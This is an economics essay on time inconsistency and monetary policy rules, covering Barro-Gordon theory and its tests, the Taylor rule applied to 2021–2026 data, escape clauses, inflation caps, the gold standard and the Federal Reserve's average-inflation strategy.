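American inflation rose from the early 1960s to the early 1980s and then fell. Natural unemployment followed a similar path, as Barro and Gordon's theory requires. *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation* (Ireland, 1998) tested this link with quarterly data for 1960 to 1997. Both inflation and unemployment drifted rather than returning to a fixed average. If the theory is right, they should have drifted together, so that inflation minus some multiple of unemployment stayed within a stable range. The tests rejected the hypothesis that there was no such link at the 5% significance level.

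The theory was much worse at explaining changes from one quarter to the next. It restricts how inflation and unemployment may move together in the short run, and Ireland compared a statistical model that satisfied these restrictions with one that did not. The test score was 275, and any score above 29.6 would have rejected the theory at the 0.1% level. The main reason was that inflation's departures from its long-run link with unemployment lasted much longer than the theory allows. Ireland did not find this failure surprising for a model of three simple equations.

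The long-run result is weaker support than it may seem, because each series rose once and fell once, as did many other things over those decades. *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* applies Ireland's approach to other rich countries and finds that the model fits only the American data. Inflation in many of these countries rose and fell at about the same time as in the United States, so an explanation that works only there is doubtful. Doyle and Lam, in *Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis-Inflation Consistent with the Cross Country Data?*, add that all the main theories broadly fit the American figures, so researchers often choose the one that seems most plausible.

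The main rival theory is that policymakers misunderstood how the economy worked. Ireland attributes one version to Bradford DeLong and John Taylor, and notes that Thomas Sargent also explored the idea. In this account, policymakers acted on the early belief that steady inflation could keep unemployment lower, and learned from the policy's failure.

The belief was reasonable at the time. Blinder (2021) recalls that the data at first seemed to contradict Friedman and Phelps. In 1970 the economist Robert Gordon estimated that an extra point of expected inflation added only 0.45 points to actual inflation. If so, wages and prices would never fully adjust to steady inflation, which could then keep unemployment down permanently. By 1972 Gordon's estimate had risen to a full point when expected inflation was around 7%, and Blinder dates the end of the debate to 1972 or 1973. Inflation stayed high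 for years afterwards, so this mistake cannot fully explain it.

Athanasios Orphanides pointed to a different mistake. As Chappell and McGregor summarize his findings, policymakers in the 1970s responded to events much as a modern central bank would, but misjudged the natural rate of unemployment. Gordon's textbook put the natural rate for the mid-1970s at 5.4% in its 1981 edition and 6.0% in its 1993 edition. Policymakers who relied on the lower figure would have thought the economy had spare capacity when it had little.

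Overestimating natural output can produce the same inflation as time inconsistency. In the example with a loss of 32, suppose the bank wants only natural output but overestimates it by 4 points. It will mistake normal output for a slump and try to end it, which may produce the same 4% inflation. It is therefore hard to tell from inflation and unemployment figures whether a central bank aimed above natural output or overestimated it.

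Officials' statements from the time are also evidence. According to Chappell and McGregor, most members of Burns's committee did not fully accept Friedman's theory, but they knew that looser policy would help jobs first and raise prices later. In May 1971 Darryl Francis, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told them that faster money growth had raised prices without lowering average unemployment. In July 1977 a staff economist suggested that changes in the workforce had made 6.25% a fairly good unemployment rate. Charles Partee, a committee member, replied that he had heard nothing in Washington to suggest anyone would accept that rate. By then, at least some officials knew that the natural rate had risen and thought that politicians would not tolerate it. This fits Barro and Gordon's theory better than the idea that they made an honest mistake.

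Other remarks fit the theory less well. In January 1978 Lawrence Roos, who had succeeded Francis in St. Louis, compared the committee to an alcoholic who takes one small drink after another and always plans to reform later. Chappell and McGregor count this as evidence for time inconsistency, but the comparison describes present bias at least as well. They acknowledge that they had to select their quotations and that reading records cannot rigorously test one theory against another. DeLong found no sign in the Federal Reserve's deliberations that time inconsistency played any part.

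Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini reply that the theory does not predict that officials will plot to surprise the public. Once people expect high inflation, a central bank keeps it high because lowering it would cause a recession, as in the example. Officials in that position would talk about the harm unemployment does, as Burns's colleagues did.

This defence makes the theory harder to refute, because central bankers who had only misjudged the economy would also fear a recession. How long inflation lasts is more informative. A bank that aimed only for natural output, and knew its level, would respond to expected inflation of 4% by cutting inflation to 2% and accepting output 2% below natural. As expectations fell, it would cut inflation again. If inflation stays high for years without such cuts, and no new shocks explain it, the bank probably either wants more than natural output or doesn't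 know what natural output is.

New shocks hit the economy in the 1970s, above all to food and oil prices, and Blinder blamed them for much of the decade's trouble. But a central bank has to decide how far to let such shocks spread to other prices. In August 1975 Burns told his committee that if it always made room for them, it would be "validating a never-ending inflationary trend". The committee then left its interest rate target unchanged, although inflation was already high.

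Chappell and McGregor argue that mistakes alone cannot explain such choices, since officials could see inflation rising and had years to change course. This is a good argument against the idea that officials still believed in a lasting trade-off late in the decade. It is weaker against Orphanides's explanation, because nobody can observe the natural rate directly and a mistake about it may take years to discover. Most plausibly, mistaken beliefs did much to start the inflation, and political pressure and reluctance to cause a recession then helped keep it going.

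The two theories also differ on whether high inflation could return. If ignorance caused the inflation, better economics has removed the cause. Ireland thought the United States had merely been lucky in the 1980s and 1990s, when natural unemployment fell and reduced the temptation to inflate. He wanted the Federal Reserve to have a mandate that put less weight on jobs and committed it more credibly to low inflation before natural unemployment rose again.

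## Policy rules from fixed money growth to the Taylor rule

Economists proposed binding central banks long before anyone had described time inconsistency. In *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936), the Chicago economist Henry Simons argued that a free economy is a game with definite rules, and that a stable rule about money matters more than most of the others. He considered fixing the quantity of money but preferred, at least for a time, to have the central bank stabilize the price level, because people sometimes suddenly start spending money faster or slower.

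Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, treats the choice as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a central bank has wide powers and an instruction to promote economic well-being. At the other, it must buy government bonds every week so that its holdings grow by 4% a year, and its officials have no discretion.

### Friedman's fixed growth rate

Milton Friedman's 1960 proposal was close to the second extreme. The Federal Reserve would make the money supply grow at a constant rate, whatever happened to output or prices. Buol and Vaughan give his range as 3% to 5% a year for M2, which consists mostly of cash and bank deposits, and add that he cared more about having a constraint than about the exact number.

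Friedman argued for fixed money growth because he thought policymakers knew too little to time their interventions well. His historical research had persuaded him that the Federal Reserve had often destabilized the economy, and he thought monetary policy worked after a long delay that was hard to predict. Suppose a central bank expands the money supply in a recession that will last another year. The expansion helps if it takes effect after six months, but feeds the next boom if it takes effect after eighteen. Officials who cannot predict the delay may do less harm by not trying to counter recessions this way.

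Fischer found this only partly convincing. Officials can allow for a long delay if they know how long it is. An unpredictable delay is a better argument, but it usually justifies a gentler response to recessions rather than none. Friedman also hoped that a rule would shield the central bank from politicians and give the public a standard by which to judge it. Fischer accepted the first point but doubted the second, because keeping money growth at the promised rate matters little if prices and jobs do badly.

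The case for fixed money growth also had a logical gap. If 4% growth is the best policy, a central bank with discretion can choose 4% every year and still do something else in an emergency. Discretion therefore seemed at least as good as any rule. Friedman could reply that real officials make mistakes and give in to pressure, but he had no argument against giving discretion to competent officials who were under no pressure. Kydland and Prescott supplied one in 1977 by showing that the option to depart from the rule itself does harm.

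By the time rules had this stronger defence, Friedman's own rule was in trouble. Total spending equals the quantity of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar changes hands, so if money grows by 4% and velocity is steady, spending grows by 4%. If output grows by 3%, prices then rise by about 1%. But if velocity falls by 5%, the same money growth leaves total spending about 1% lower than the year before, and the country probably has a recession. Velocity proved unstable in the 1980s. Some of its movements were predictable, and Fischer saw no reason to ignore them except a fear that any active policy would go wrong.

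### Taylor's formula

The Stanford economist John Taylor offered a rule that responds to events. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, drew on a comparison of nine economic models, in which central banks kept output and prices steadier by reacting to them directly than by aiming at the money supply or the exchange rate. His formula sets the federal funds rate, which American banks charge each other for overnight loans and which the Federal Reserve steers:

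interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the neutral real rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. The 2 in the bracket is the inflation target. When inflation is 2% and output is at its natural level, the formula gives 4%. When inflation is 4% and output is 2% below natural, it gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 1 = 6%.

Inflation enters the formula twice, so each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. The interest rate has to rise by more than inflation because borrowers care about the real rate. If inflation rises from 2% to 4% with output at its natural level, the formula raises the interest rate from 4% to 7%, and the real rate goes from 2% to 3%. Borrowing becomes more expensive and spending slows. If a cautious central bank raised its rate only from 4% to 5%, the real rate would fall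 from 2% to 1%, even though the bank would seem to be fighting inflation. People would borrow and spend more, and inflation would keep rising.

Applying the formula today requires a choice of price index. Taylor used the GDP deflator, which covers everything a country produces, over the previous four quarters. The Federal Reserve's target refers to the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), and many economists prefer the "core" version, which leaves out food and energy. In October 2026 core PCE inflation was 3.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). The output gap was probably small. In September, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh put unemployment at about 4.1% and described new claims for unemployment benefit as consistent with full employment, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening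 Statement* (2026). With a gap of zero, the formula gives

2 + 3.3 + 0.5 × 1.3 + 0 = 5.95%

The actual rate was between 3.75% and 4%. With total PCE inflation of 3.8%, the formula gives 6.7%. With core inflation, Taylor's original formula gives the actual rate only if output was about 4% below its natural level.

### Rule, target and habit

Taylor's formula is an instrument rule. It sets the interest rate, which the central bank controls, using a few published figures. An inflation target instead sets a public goal and lets officials decide how to reach it. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, called this approach "constrained discretion". Taylor objects in *Rules Versus Discretion: Assessing the Debate Over the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2017) that a goal without a strategy for reaching it "ends up being all tactics". His best argument is that an instrument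 rule makes officials easier to hold accountable. Today's inflation reflects decisions made a year or two ago, so a missed target reveals little about what officials are doing now, whereas anyone can check the current interest rate against a formula.

In a 2013 debate, the economist Larry Summers said he would rather have a doctor who responded to his condition than one who was predictable. This is a good objection to Friedman's rule, which fixes money growth regardless of the state of the economy. It is weaker against the Taylor rule, which responds to inflation and output. Taylor answered that doctors who follow checklists get better results than those who improvise.

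Writing down an instrument rule or a target does not make it a commitment. Taylor took his coefficients from research on models rather than fitting them to the Federal Reserve's behaviour, yet the actual interest rate stayed very close to his formula from 1987 to 1992. The main exception came after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Federal Reserve eased policy. This broke no promise, because the Federal Reserve had never adopted the formula, and setting rates close to it for several years did not commit the Federal Reserve to doing so in future.

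The difference matters for inflation bias because a promise of low inflation helps only if people believe it, and they have little reason to believe it if the bank can drop the formula at any time. Taylor acknowledged that policymakers must commit to a rule for years to gain credibility, but he did not say what would hold them to it. He suggested that staff include the formula's result in the papers for each interest rate meeting.

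Taylor also did not want officials to follow the formula mechanically. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46. Applied literally, the formula called for a higher interest rate than it would have without the shock. Taylor thought this would have been a mistake, because the price of oil for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4, which suggested that the shock would pass. He thought officials could keep interest rates on the path they would otherwise have followed and still be following a rule, in the broader sense of a systematic plan. This is sensible economics, but it lets officials decide which price rises count when they are tempted to tolerate inflation. The same argument continues today, with Xinhua reporting that some American policymakers regard the effects of tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others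 fear that they are spreading through the economy.

### Numbers that nobody can observe

Officials can look up the inflation rate, but they have to estimate the output gap, and the estimate may change years later. In a 2001 paper, Athanasios Orphanides recalculated Taylor's rule with the information that the Federal Reserve had when it set rates, and the resulting interest rates differed considerably from those based on revised data. Taylor himself had measured output against a trend line for 1984 to 1992, which officials could not have known in 1987.

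A lasting error about natural output leads to a lasting error in inflation. If officials overestimate natural output by 4%, they see a gap of −4 when output is really at its natural level, and the formula gives an interest rate 2 points too low. Inflation then rises until the formula's inflation term, 0.5 × (inflation − 2), adds those 2 points back. This happens when inflation reaches 6%, where it settles even though officials have followed the rule faithfully and aimed for 2%. If Orphanides is right about what went wrong in the 1970s, a policy rule can remove the temptation to inflate and still leave a country with the inflation of that decade.

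Current estimates of the output gap also differ. Econbrowser's *Output Gaps, Again* (2026) charts figures based on work by the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the OECD. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Warsh is not worried that strong growth is causing inflation, partly because he thinks rising productivity lets the economy grow faster without it. If he is right, natural output is higher than the usual estimates and the formula should give a lower rate. If he is wrong, he is making the error just described.

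Nobody can observe the neutral real rate either. Taylor set it at 2%, but by 2017 the average estimate among Federal Reserve officials was at least a percentage point lower. Using 1% instead lowers the formula's result for October 2026 from 5.95% to 4.95%. If the true rate is 1% and the central bank keeps using 2%, policy is too tight and inflation eventually settles at zero. Taylor replies in his 2017 review that this uncertainty is just as much a problem for discretion, and that a central bank can simply update the number in its rule. Both points are fair, but a central bank that can update the number for good reasons can also change it for convenience, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference.

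There are also many versions of the formula to choose from. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, sets out four. All of them use core PCE inflation, and they replace the output gap with figures for unemployment:

- The Taylor (1993) rule raises the interest rate by one point for each point by which unemployment is below its long-run level.
- The balanced-approach rule raises it by two points instead of one.
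- The adjusted Taylor rule keeps the rate low for longer after a recession in which the original formula called for a rate below zero, to make up for the stimulus that the central bank could not provide.
- The first-difference rule starts from the previous quarter's interest rate and adjusts it for inflation and for the change in unemployment over the past year. It needs no estimate of the neutral rate or of long-run unemployment, but research suggests that it often makes inflation and employment less stable.

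Some economists would target nominal GDP, the total value of output at current prices, so that officials do not have to estimate natural output. Fischer points out that if a supply shock raises prices by 5%, a central bank following a fixed path for nominal GDP must let real output fall by 5% to stay on it. Few governments would accept that if asked directly.

These differences can substantially change the interest rate a rule prescribes. In July 2026, the *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) from the newsletter Fed Agenda gave rates of 6.01% under the original Taylor rule, 4.24% under a modified one and 3.76% under a rule for the level of nominal GDP. In September, *Where Should We Be, Taylor Rule Wise?* (Chinn 2026) gave rates between 5.32% and 6.54%, using the default settings of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's online calculator. The day before, Brooks (2026) had used the Federal Reserve's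 own forecasts in *Is the Fed Behind the Curve?* and concluded that its interest rate was not far too low. A central bank that can choose among these versions after seeing the data gives up very little discretion.

The best argument for the Taylor rule is that simple rules perform reasonably well in many different models of the economy, whereas policies designed to be ideal in one model can do badly in another. That is a reason to pick one simple rule and stay with it, even though nobody can show it is the best.

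### Making the Federal Reserve explain itself

Taylor did not propose writing a rule into law in his 1993 article. He later supported legislation because he believed that the Federal Reserve had abandoned rule-like policy around 2003, when it kept interest rates well below the level his formula prescribed. The Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act would have required the Federal Reserve to describe its strategy or rule for setting interest rates and how this differed from a "reference rule", which was Taylor's. The Federal Reserve would have chosen the strategy itself, and could have changed or departed from it if it explained why. The House passed the bill, but it never became law.

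There was a precedent in the law that, from 1977 to 2000, required the Federal Reserve to report the ranges in which it expected the money supply to grow but did not specify those ranges. The economist Allan Meltzer told a Senate committee that members of Congress are busy and cannot question a specialist on equal terms. With a declared rule, they could at least ask why the Federal Reserve had not done what it said.

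Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress that it should not "chain itself to any mechanical rule". Taylor pointed out that the bill did not require this, and he was willing to amend it to make that clearer. Bernanke's disagreement was more fundamental, since he thought that public goals were enough. He also argued that interest rates had not been too low after 2003, because a Taylor rule gave lower rates when it used forecasts of inflation instead of actual inflation. Taylor replied that the forecasts had turned out too low. Their exchange suggests that in hearings under the FORM Act, each side might have defended its own version of the formula.

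The evidence that rule-like policy works better is suggestive at most. Taylor's 2017 review cites studies that measure discretion as the distance between the actual interest rate and a rule's prescription. In these studies, the economy did better when this distance was small, especially from 1985 to 2003. But a severe financial crisis both harms the economy and drives interest rates to zero, where a central bank may be unable to follow the rule. Bad times may therefore cause departures from the rule, rather than only result from them. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, blamed the later deterioration on financial instability.

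The bill would have been a weak commitment device, because it imposed no penalty beyond an uncomfortable hearing and the Federal Reserve could have rewritten its rule at any time. But it would have made departures from the rule easier for the public to see, and therefore to punish. The Federal Reserve has done some of this voluntarily since 2017 by comparing its interest rate with several rules in its reports to Congress, though it still considers strictly following any one of them undesirable.

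### The test of 2021 and 2022

American inflation rose quickly in 2021, but the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. The table applies three of the Fed's formulas to rounded official data. Core PCE inflation was about 3.5% in mid-2021 and about 5% at the end of both 2021 and 2022. Over the same three dates, unemployment fell from 5.9% to 4.2% and then to 3.6%. The calculation assumes a neutral real rate of 0.5% and long-run unemployment of 4%, both close to officials' estimates at the time.

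| | Mid-2021 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (1993) rule | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| Balanced-approach rule | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| First-difference rule | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Actual target range | 0–0.25% | 0–0.25% | 4.25–4.5% |

In the middle of 2021 the formulas disagreed widely. The first-difference rule gave 8% only because unemployment had been 13% a year earlier, during the first wave of the pandemic, and few economists would have recommended such a rate. By the end of 2021 the formulas still differed by 3 percentage points, but all gave rates at least 4 points above the actual one. Measurement problems cannot explain a gap of that size. The figures for the end of 2022 are harder to interpret because, as the Federal Reserve cautions, such calculations ignore how the economy would have changed if officials had followed the rule. Higher interest rates in 2021 would probably have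 reduced inflation in 2022, and therefore the rates the formulas prescribed.

The Federal Reserve's departure from Taylor's formula in 2021 does not show that it gave in to the temptation to create surprise inflation. For part of that year it was doing what it had announced in September 2020, when it said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had recovered and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. A promise to keep rates low after a recession can be a useful commitment, and the adjusted Taylor rule builds in a similar delay.

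The announcement explains only part of the delay, because inflation was far above 2% well before the end of the year. Officials also believed that the price rises would be short-lived. Taylor had made the same judgement about oil in 1990, and the price fell within months. In 2021 officials were wrong, and by the end of 2022 they had raised the interest rate by more than 4 percentage points.

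## How much freedom a rule should leave

In the example with losses of 16, 8 and 32, zero inflation was the best policy a central bank could credibly promise because the economy faced no shocks. When shocks affect output, a rigid promise keeps the bank from responding to them, and a large enough shock can make discretion the better choice.

### A shock that only the bank sees in time

Suppose that a random shock, s, moves output after people have signed their wage contracts:

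y = p − e + s

The bank observes a shock s before it chooses inflation. Let s be −6 in a quarter of years (a slump), 0 in half of them and +6 in the remaining quarter (a boom). The shock averages zero, so its variance is the average of its square, which is 18. The loss is still p² + (y − 4)².

If the bank always delivers zero inflation, people expect zero and the loss is (s − 4)². This comes to 100 in a slump, 16 in a normal year and 4 in a boom, for an average of 34.

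Under discretion, the bank takes expected inflation as given and does best by setting p = (e + 4 − s)/2. Because s averages zero, people's forecast is right on average only if they expect 4%, as before. The bank then chooses p = 4 − s/2, which offsets half of each shock. The loss is 98 in a slump, 32 in a normal year and 2 in a boom, with an average of 41.

If the bank can bind itself to the rule p = −s/2, it responds to shocks just as strongly as under discretion, but inflation averages zero, so people expect zero. The average loss falls to 25. No other response does better, because a bank that offsets a fraction k of each shock has an average loss of 16 + 18k² + 18(1 − k)², which is lowest when k is one half.

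| | Inflation in a slump | Normal year | Boom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34 |
| Discretion | 7% | 4% | 1% | 41 |
| Rule that responds to the shock | 3% | 0% | −3% | 25 |

For a shock with variance V, the average loss is 16 + V under the rigid rule and 32 + V/2 under discretion, so discretion is better once V exceeds 32. If slumps and booms moved output by 8 points instead of 6, the variance would be 32 and both policies would have an average loss of 48. The rule that responds to the shock has an average loss of 16 + V/2, which is lower than both for any positive V.

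### Why nobody can write the ideal rule

The ideal rule fits on one line only because the example has one kind of shock, with three possible values. No real rule can list every circumstance. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, consider a central bank that doesn't know the right model of the economy or how likely each shock is. It would be harmful for the bank to delay its response to a rare shock until economists had formally worked out the right one. They favour combining some discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can verify.

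Even a complete list of shocks would not be enough if only the bank could tell which one had occurred. Under the ideal rule, the bank must deliver zero inflation in a normal year, and the loss is 16. If it falsely reports a slump, it can create 3% inflation when people expected zero, and the loss falls to 10. In a boom, it would gain by reporting a normal year. People who understood this would stop expecting zero inflation, and the rule would lose its advantage over discretion.

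*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies this problem of private information, meaning facts known to the bank but not the public. It argues that a bank without private information needs no discretion in ordinary times, because society can work out the best policy just as easily. The paper cites research by Christina and David Romer as possible evidence that the Federal Reserve does have private information. An earlier version challenges anyone who believes both that central banks in rich countries have little private information and that they should have a lot of discretion. Flood and Isard's argument only partly answers this challenge, because it justifies discretion in rare emergencies, which Athey and colleagues already accept, but not at ordinary interest-rate meetings.

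### Escape clauses

An escape clause, which some AI developers have also written into their safety frameworks, allows a rule to be suspended in stated circumstances or for a stated penalty. Suppose the bank must keep inflation at zero except in a slump, when it may choose any rate. It will then choose 5.7%. If people know that one year in four is a slump, they will expect inflation of 1.4% on average. The average loss is 31.1, which is lower than under the rigid rule but well above 25. Part of the loss arises in normal years, when people expect 1.4% inflation and get zero, so output is 1.4% below its natural level.

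If officials could freely decide whether there is a slump, they would use the escape clause every year. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, examines a remedy in which officials personally lose something, such as political support, when they use the clause. In the running example, suppose this penalty is equivalent to a loss of 20. When people expect 1.4% inflation, using the clause would reduce the loss by 14.7 in a normal year and by 65.3 in a slump. Only the second reduction exceeds the penalty, so officials use the clause only in slumps, as intended.

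But if people fear that officials will use the clause in normal years too, and so expect inflation of 3.6%, keeping inflation at zero in a normal year would push output 3.6% below its natural level. Using the clause would reduce the loss by 28.9, which is more than the cost of 20, so officials use it, as people feared. The average loss is then 38.2, which is higher than with no escape clause.

Obstfeld found the same problem in a model of governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a political penalty. In one of his examples, the government devalues in 13.5% of periods if markets expect it to devalue rarely, and in 44.6% if they expect it to devalue often. The penalty is the same in both cases, but the second outcome is worse than a permanently fixed rate. He thought something like this probably explained Italy's troubles at the time. In 1989 the Italian government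 paid 12.7% interest on three-month loans, while German banks lent to each other at 7.1%, and Italian unemployment was 12.0%. Obstfeld acknowledged that Italy's large public debt also gave lenders reason to doubt its promises.

A higher penalty can help. In the running example, a penalty of 40 deters officials from using the clause in normal years, even if people expect 3.6% inflation, but still lets them use it in slumps. But choosing the right penalty requires knowing how large and frequent the shocks are and what officials want. Obstfeld doubts that anyone knows a real economy in such detail.

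In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 proposal, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to override the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker ignores the government's wishes when shocks are small. In a severe slump, the banker allows just enough inflation to make an override not worth the penalty. The power can therefore affect policy even if the government never uses it. British law similarly allows the Treasury to give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances. Lohmann's arrangement works best if the government can choose both the penalty for an override and how strongly the banker dislikes inflation, but it can hardly measure the banker's dislike of inflation.

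### A cap on inflation

Athey and colleagues propose a simpler solution to the problem of private information. The rule sets a maximum inflation rate, and the bank can choose any rate up to it. The bank doesn't have to report the shock, so it has no chance to misreport it. In the running example, the best cap is 1%. The bank sets inflation at the cap in slumps and normal years, and at −0.7% in booms. The average loss is 30.3, slightly lower than with the escape clause, although the cap leaves the bank little room to help in a slump.

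The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be. If the bank wanted output to be 7% above natural instead of 4%, the best cap would be zero. The bank would want to exceed that cap in every kind of year, including booms, so it would have no discretion left. Under Athey and colleagues' assumptions, a society with a severe enough time-inconsistency problem should set policy without using what its central bank knows.

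Athey and colleagues prove that more flexible bargains do not help if shocks are independent from one period to the next and follow one of a broad class of distributions. In one such bargain, the bank could exceed the cap this year in return for a lower cap next year. The lower cap would discourage the bank from exaggerating a slump, but the bank in their model wants what society wants, so punishing it next year also punishes everyone else. The personal penalty in Obstfeld's model avoids this problem because only officials bear it.

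The main practical difficulty is that no central bank controls inflation exactly. A jump in energy prices can push it above any reasonable cap, as happened in Britain in 2022. Athey and colleagues would let the cap vary with events that everyone can observe, and a jump in energy prices is one. But someone would have to decide in advance how much each event should raise the cap, which brings back part of the problem of writing a complete rule.

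Most central banks with inflation targets use the looser approach that Bernanke and Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, call "constrained discretion". Athey and colleagues see their result as a theoretical justification for this approach, since many targets take the form of a range. A target also lets outsiders judge a bank without seeing individual shocks. In the running example, inflation averages zero under the ideal rule and 4% under discretion, so after several years outsiders could tell from the average which policy the bank had followed. By then, though, people who trusted a bank that broke its promise would have signed several years of contracts based on the wrong forecast.

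### Changing the target in advance

Targets themselves change. New Zealand's first inflation target was a range of 0–2%, which became 0–3% in 1996 and 1–3% in 2002. The midpoint rose both times. The authorities may have learned that very low inflation was harmful, or they may have made the target easier to meet.

*A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets* (Clayton and Schaab, 2025) shows that a central bank can safely change its own target if it does so one period in advance. The delay matters because it removes the bank's chance to surprise anyone, as the running example without shocks shows. Suppose the bank must fix next year's inflation before unions and employers sign next year's contracts. They will expect whatever rate it fixes, so output will be at its natural level and the loss will be p² + 16, which the bank minimizes by choosing zero inflation. If the same bank, with the same aims,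 chooses after they have signed, inflation ends up at 4%.

In Clayton and Schaab's model, the bank pays a penalty for each point by which inflation exceeds the target. The bank may change the target and the size of the penalty for the next period, but not those already in force. This lets it respond to lasting changes that it sees before others do, such as a fall in the neutral real interest rate.

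The bank still has a reason to mislead firms, since they raise their prices by less now if they expect low inflation next year. But to persuade them, the bank would have to act as if it expected low inflation, which would lower its target and raise its expected penalties. In the model these two incentives cancel exactly, so the bank does best by revealing what it knows.

Clayton and Schaab assume that penalties hurt the central bank without hurting the public and, in the basic version of their model, that firms and the government have the same information. The notice must also be long enough. A year's notice would not protect the Swedish unions that signed a two-year pay deal in 2025. In an extended version of the model, almost all the promises that matter fall within five years, and the Bank of Canada also reviews its target every five years. Advance notice doesn't help with a shock that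 hits this year, because the bank must deal with it under its existing target.

### Gold in wartime

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, which limited how much money it could print. Bordo and Kydland (1990) argue in *The gold standard as a rule* that before 1914 this was a rule with an escape clause, above all in Britain. The authorities could suspend the promise during a war, on the understanding that they would restore the original price afterwards. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed in 1821. The United States suspended gold payments during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879.

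A war is a good trigger for an escape clause because everyone can see it and no government would start one just to print money. The harder part of the promise was returning to the old gold price afterwards. People had lent money during the war in the belief that the currency would regain its value. Once the government had spent their money, it could have saved a great deal by setting a new, higher price for gold. Returning to the old price also usually meant that prices in general had to fall, which hurt debtors. A government that returned anyway could hope to borrow cheaply in the next war.

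The same rule bound some countries more tightly than others. Bordo and Kydland find that some governments treated the fixed price more as a desirable goal than as an obligation. Lenders could not tell from the rule alone which kind they were dealing with.

Admirers of the gold standard point to its low average inflation. According to figures cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, inflation averaged 0.1% a year over Britain's 93 years on the classical gold standard and 0.01% a year in the United States from 1879 to 1913. Both periods begin when the country resumed payments in gold, so they leave out the wartime inflation that the escape clause allowed and much of the fall in prices that followed it. An average near zero can also result from years of rising and falling prices that cancel out.

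### The Federal Reserve's promise to make up for low inflation

The Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy also included a promise about what it would do after an emergency. Inflation had been below 2% for most of the previous decade, and officials feared that cutting interest rates to zero would not be enough in a deep recession. In August 2020 they announced that they would aim for average inflation of 2% over time. After a period of low inflation, they would try for a rate somewhat above 2%.

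If people believe such a promise, they expect higher inflation later, which lowers the real interest rate during the recession even when the nominal rate cannot fall. But the promise is time-inconsistent, because once the recession is over, the bank would rather have 2% inflation straight away. Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework* blames the strategy's failure partly on its design, because the Federal Reserve never said over how many years it would calculate the average. Suppose inflation has been 1.5% for five years. The bank could restore a 2% average with 2.5% inflation for the next five years or about 4.5% for one year. Someone negotiating a pay deal would need to know which to expect.

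The strategy was also one-sided. Binder (2024), in *Post-pandemic Inflation and Improving FAIT with Nominal GDP Level Targeting*, points out that it made up for periods when inflation was persistently below the target but not for periods when it was above. If a central bank follows inflation below 2% with inflation above 2%, but follows inflation above 2% with a return to 2%, inflation will average more than 2% over the long run. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Implications of Inflation Dynamics for Monetary Policy Strategies* (2025), still finds that a one-sided strategy can bring modest benefits as long as there is a substantial risk of interest rates hitting their lower limit.

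By May 2026, American consumer prices were 5.4% above the level they would have reached if they had risen by 2% a year since 1995. Just before the pandemic, they had been about 4% below it. The strategy cannot explain all of this change. Money and Banking also blames officials' mistaken forecasts in 2021, and notes that the war in Ukraine and the conflict with Iran raised energy prices. Expectations of inflation stayed anchored, which Money and Banking attributes to the Federal Reserve's earlier record and not to the new strategy.

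In August 2025 Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, announced that the Fed had dropped its promise to make up for low inflation. The timing limited the damage to anyone who had relied on that promise. Inflation was above 2% and interest rates were above 4%, so the promise did not require a period of extra inflation at that point. If the Fed had dropped it during a recession, with interest rates at zero, it would have broken its word to people who had borrowed because they expected higher inflation later.

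Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, has reopened the question. In June 2026 he set up five task forces to review how the Federal Reserve works, including one on inflation, and hoped that most would finish by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). Money and Banking recommends that any future promise to make up for past inflation apply to inflation both above and below target, and state the period for doing so. It also cautions that no central bank has tried a strategy this clearly specified, so nobody knows whether people would believe it. Warsh has ruled out changing the 2% target until the Federal Reserve has shown that it can meet that target. If the Federal Reserve raised the target now, after more than five years of inflation above 2%, people who had relied on the old target when lending money would lose out.

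## Whether reputation alone can make a promise binding

In the example with losses of 16, 8 and 32, the central bank gained from a surprise because the example ended after one year. A real central bank has to deal with the same unions and lenders again. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that fear of losing their trust can restrain a central bank even without a legal constraint.

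Suppose the public expects zero inflation for as long as the bank delivers it. If the bank breaks its promise, people expect the 4% inflation that discretion produces for one year and then trust the bank again. Breaking the promise lowers this year's loss by 8, from 16 to 8, but raises next year's by 16, from 16 to 32. The bank therefore keeps its promise if it gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's. If trust never returned, the extra loss of 16 would recur every year, and the bank would keep its promise if it gave each year's loss at least a third of the weight of the previous year's.

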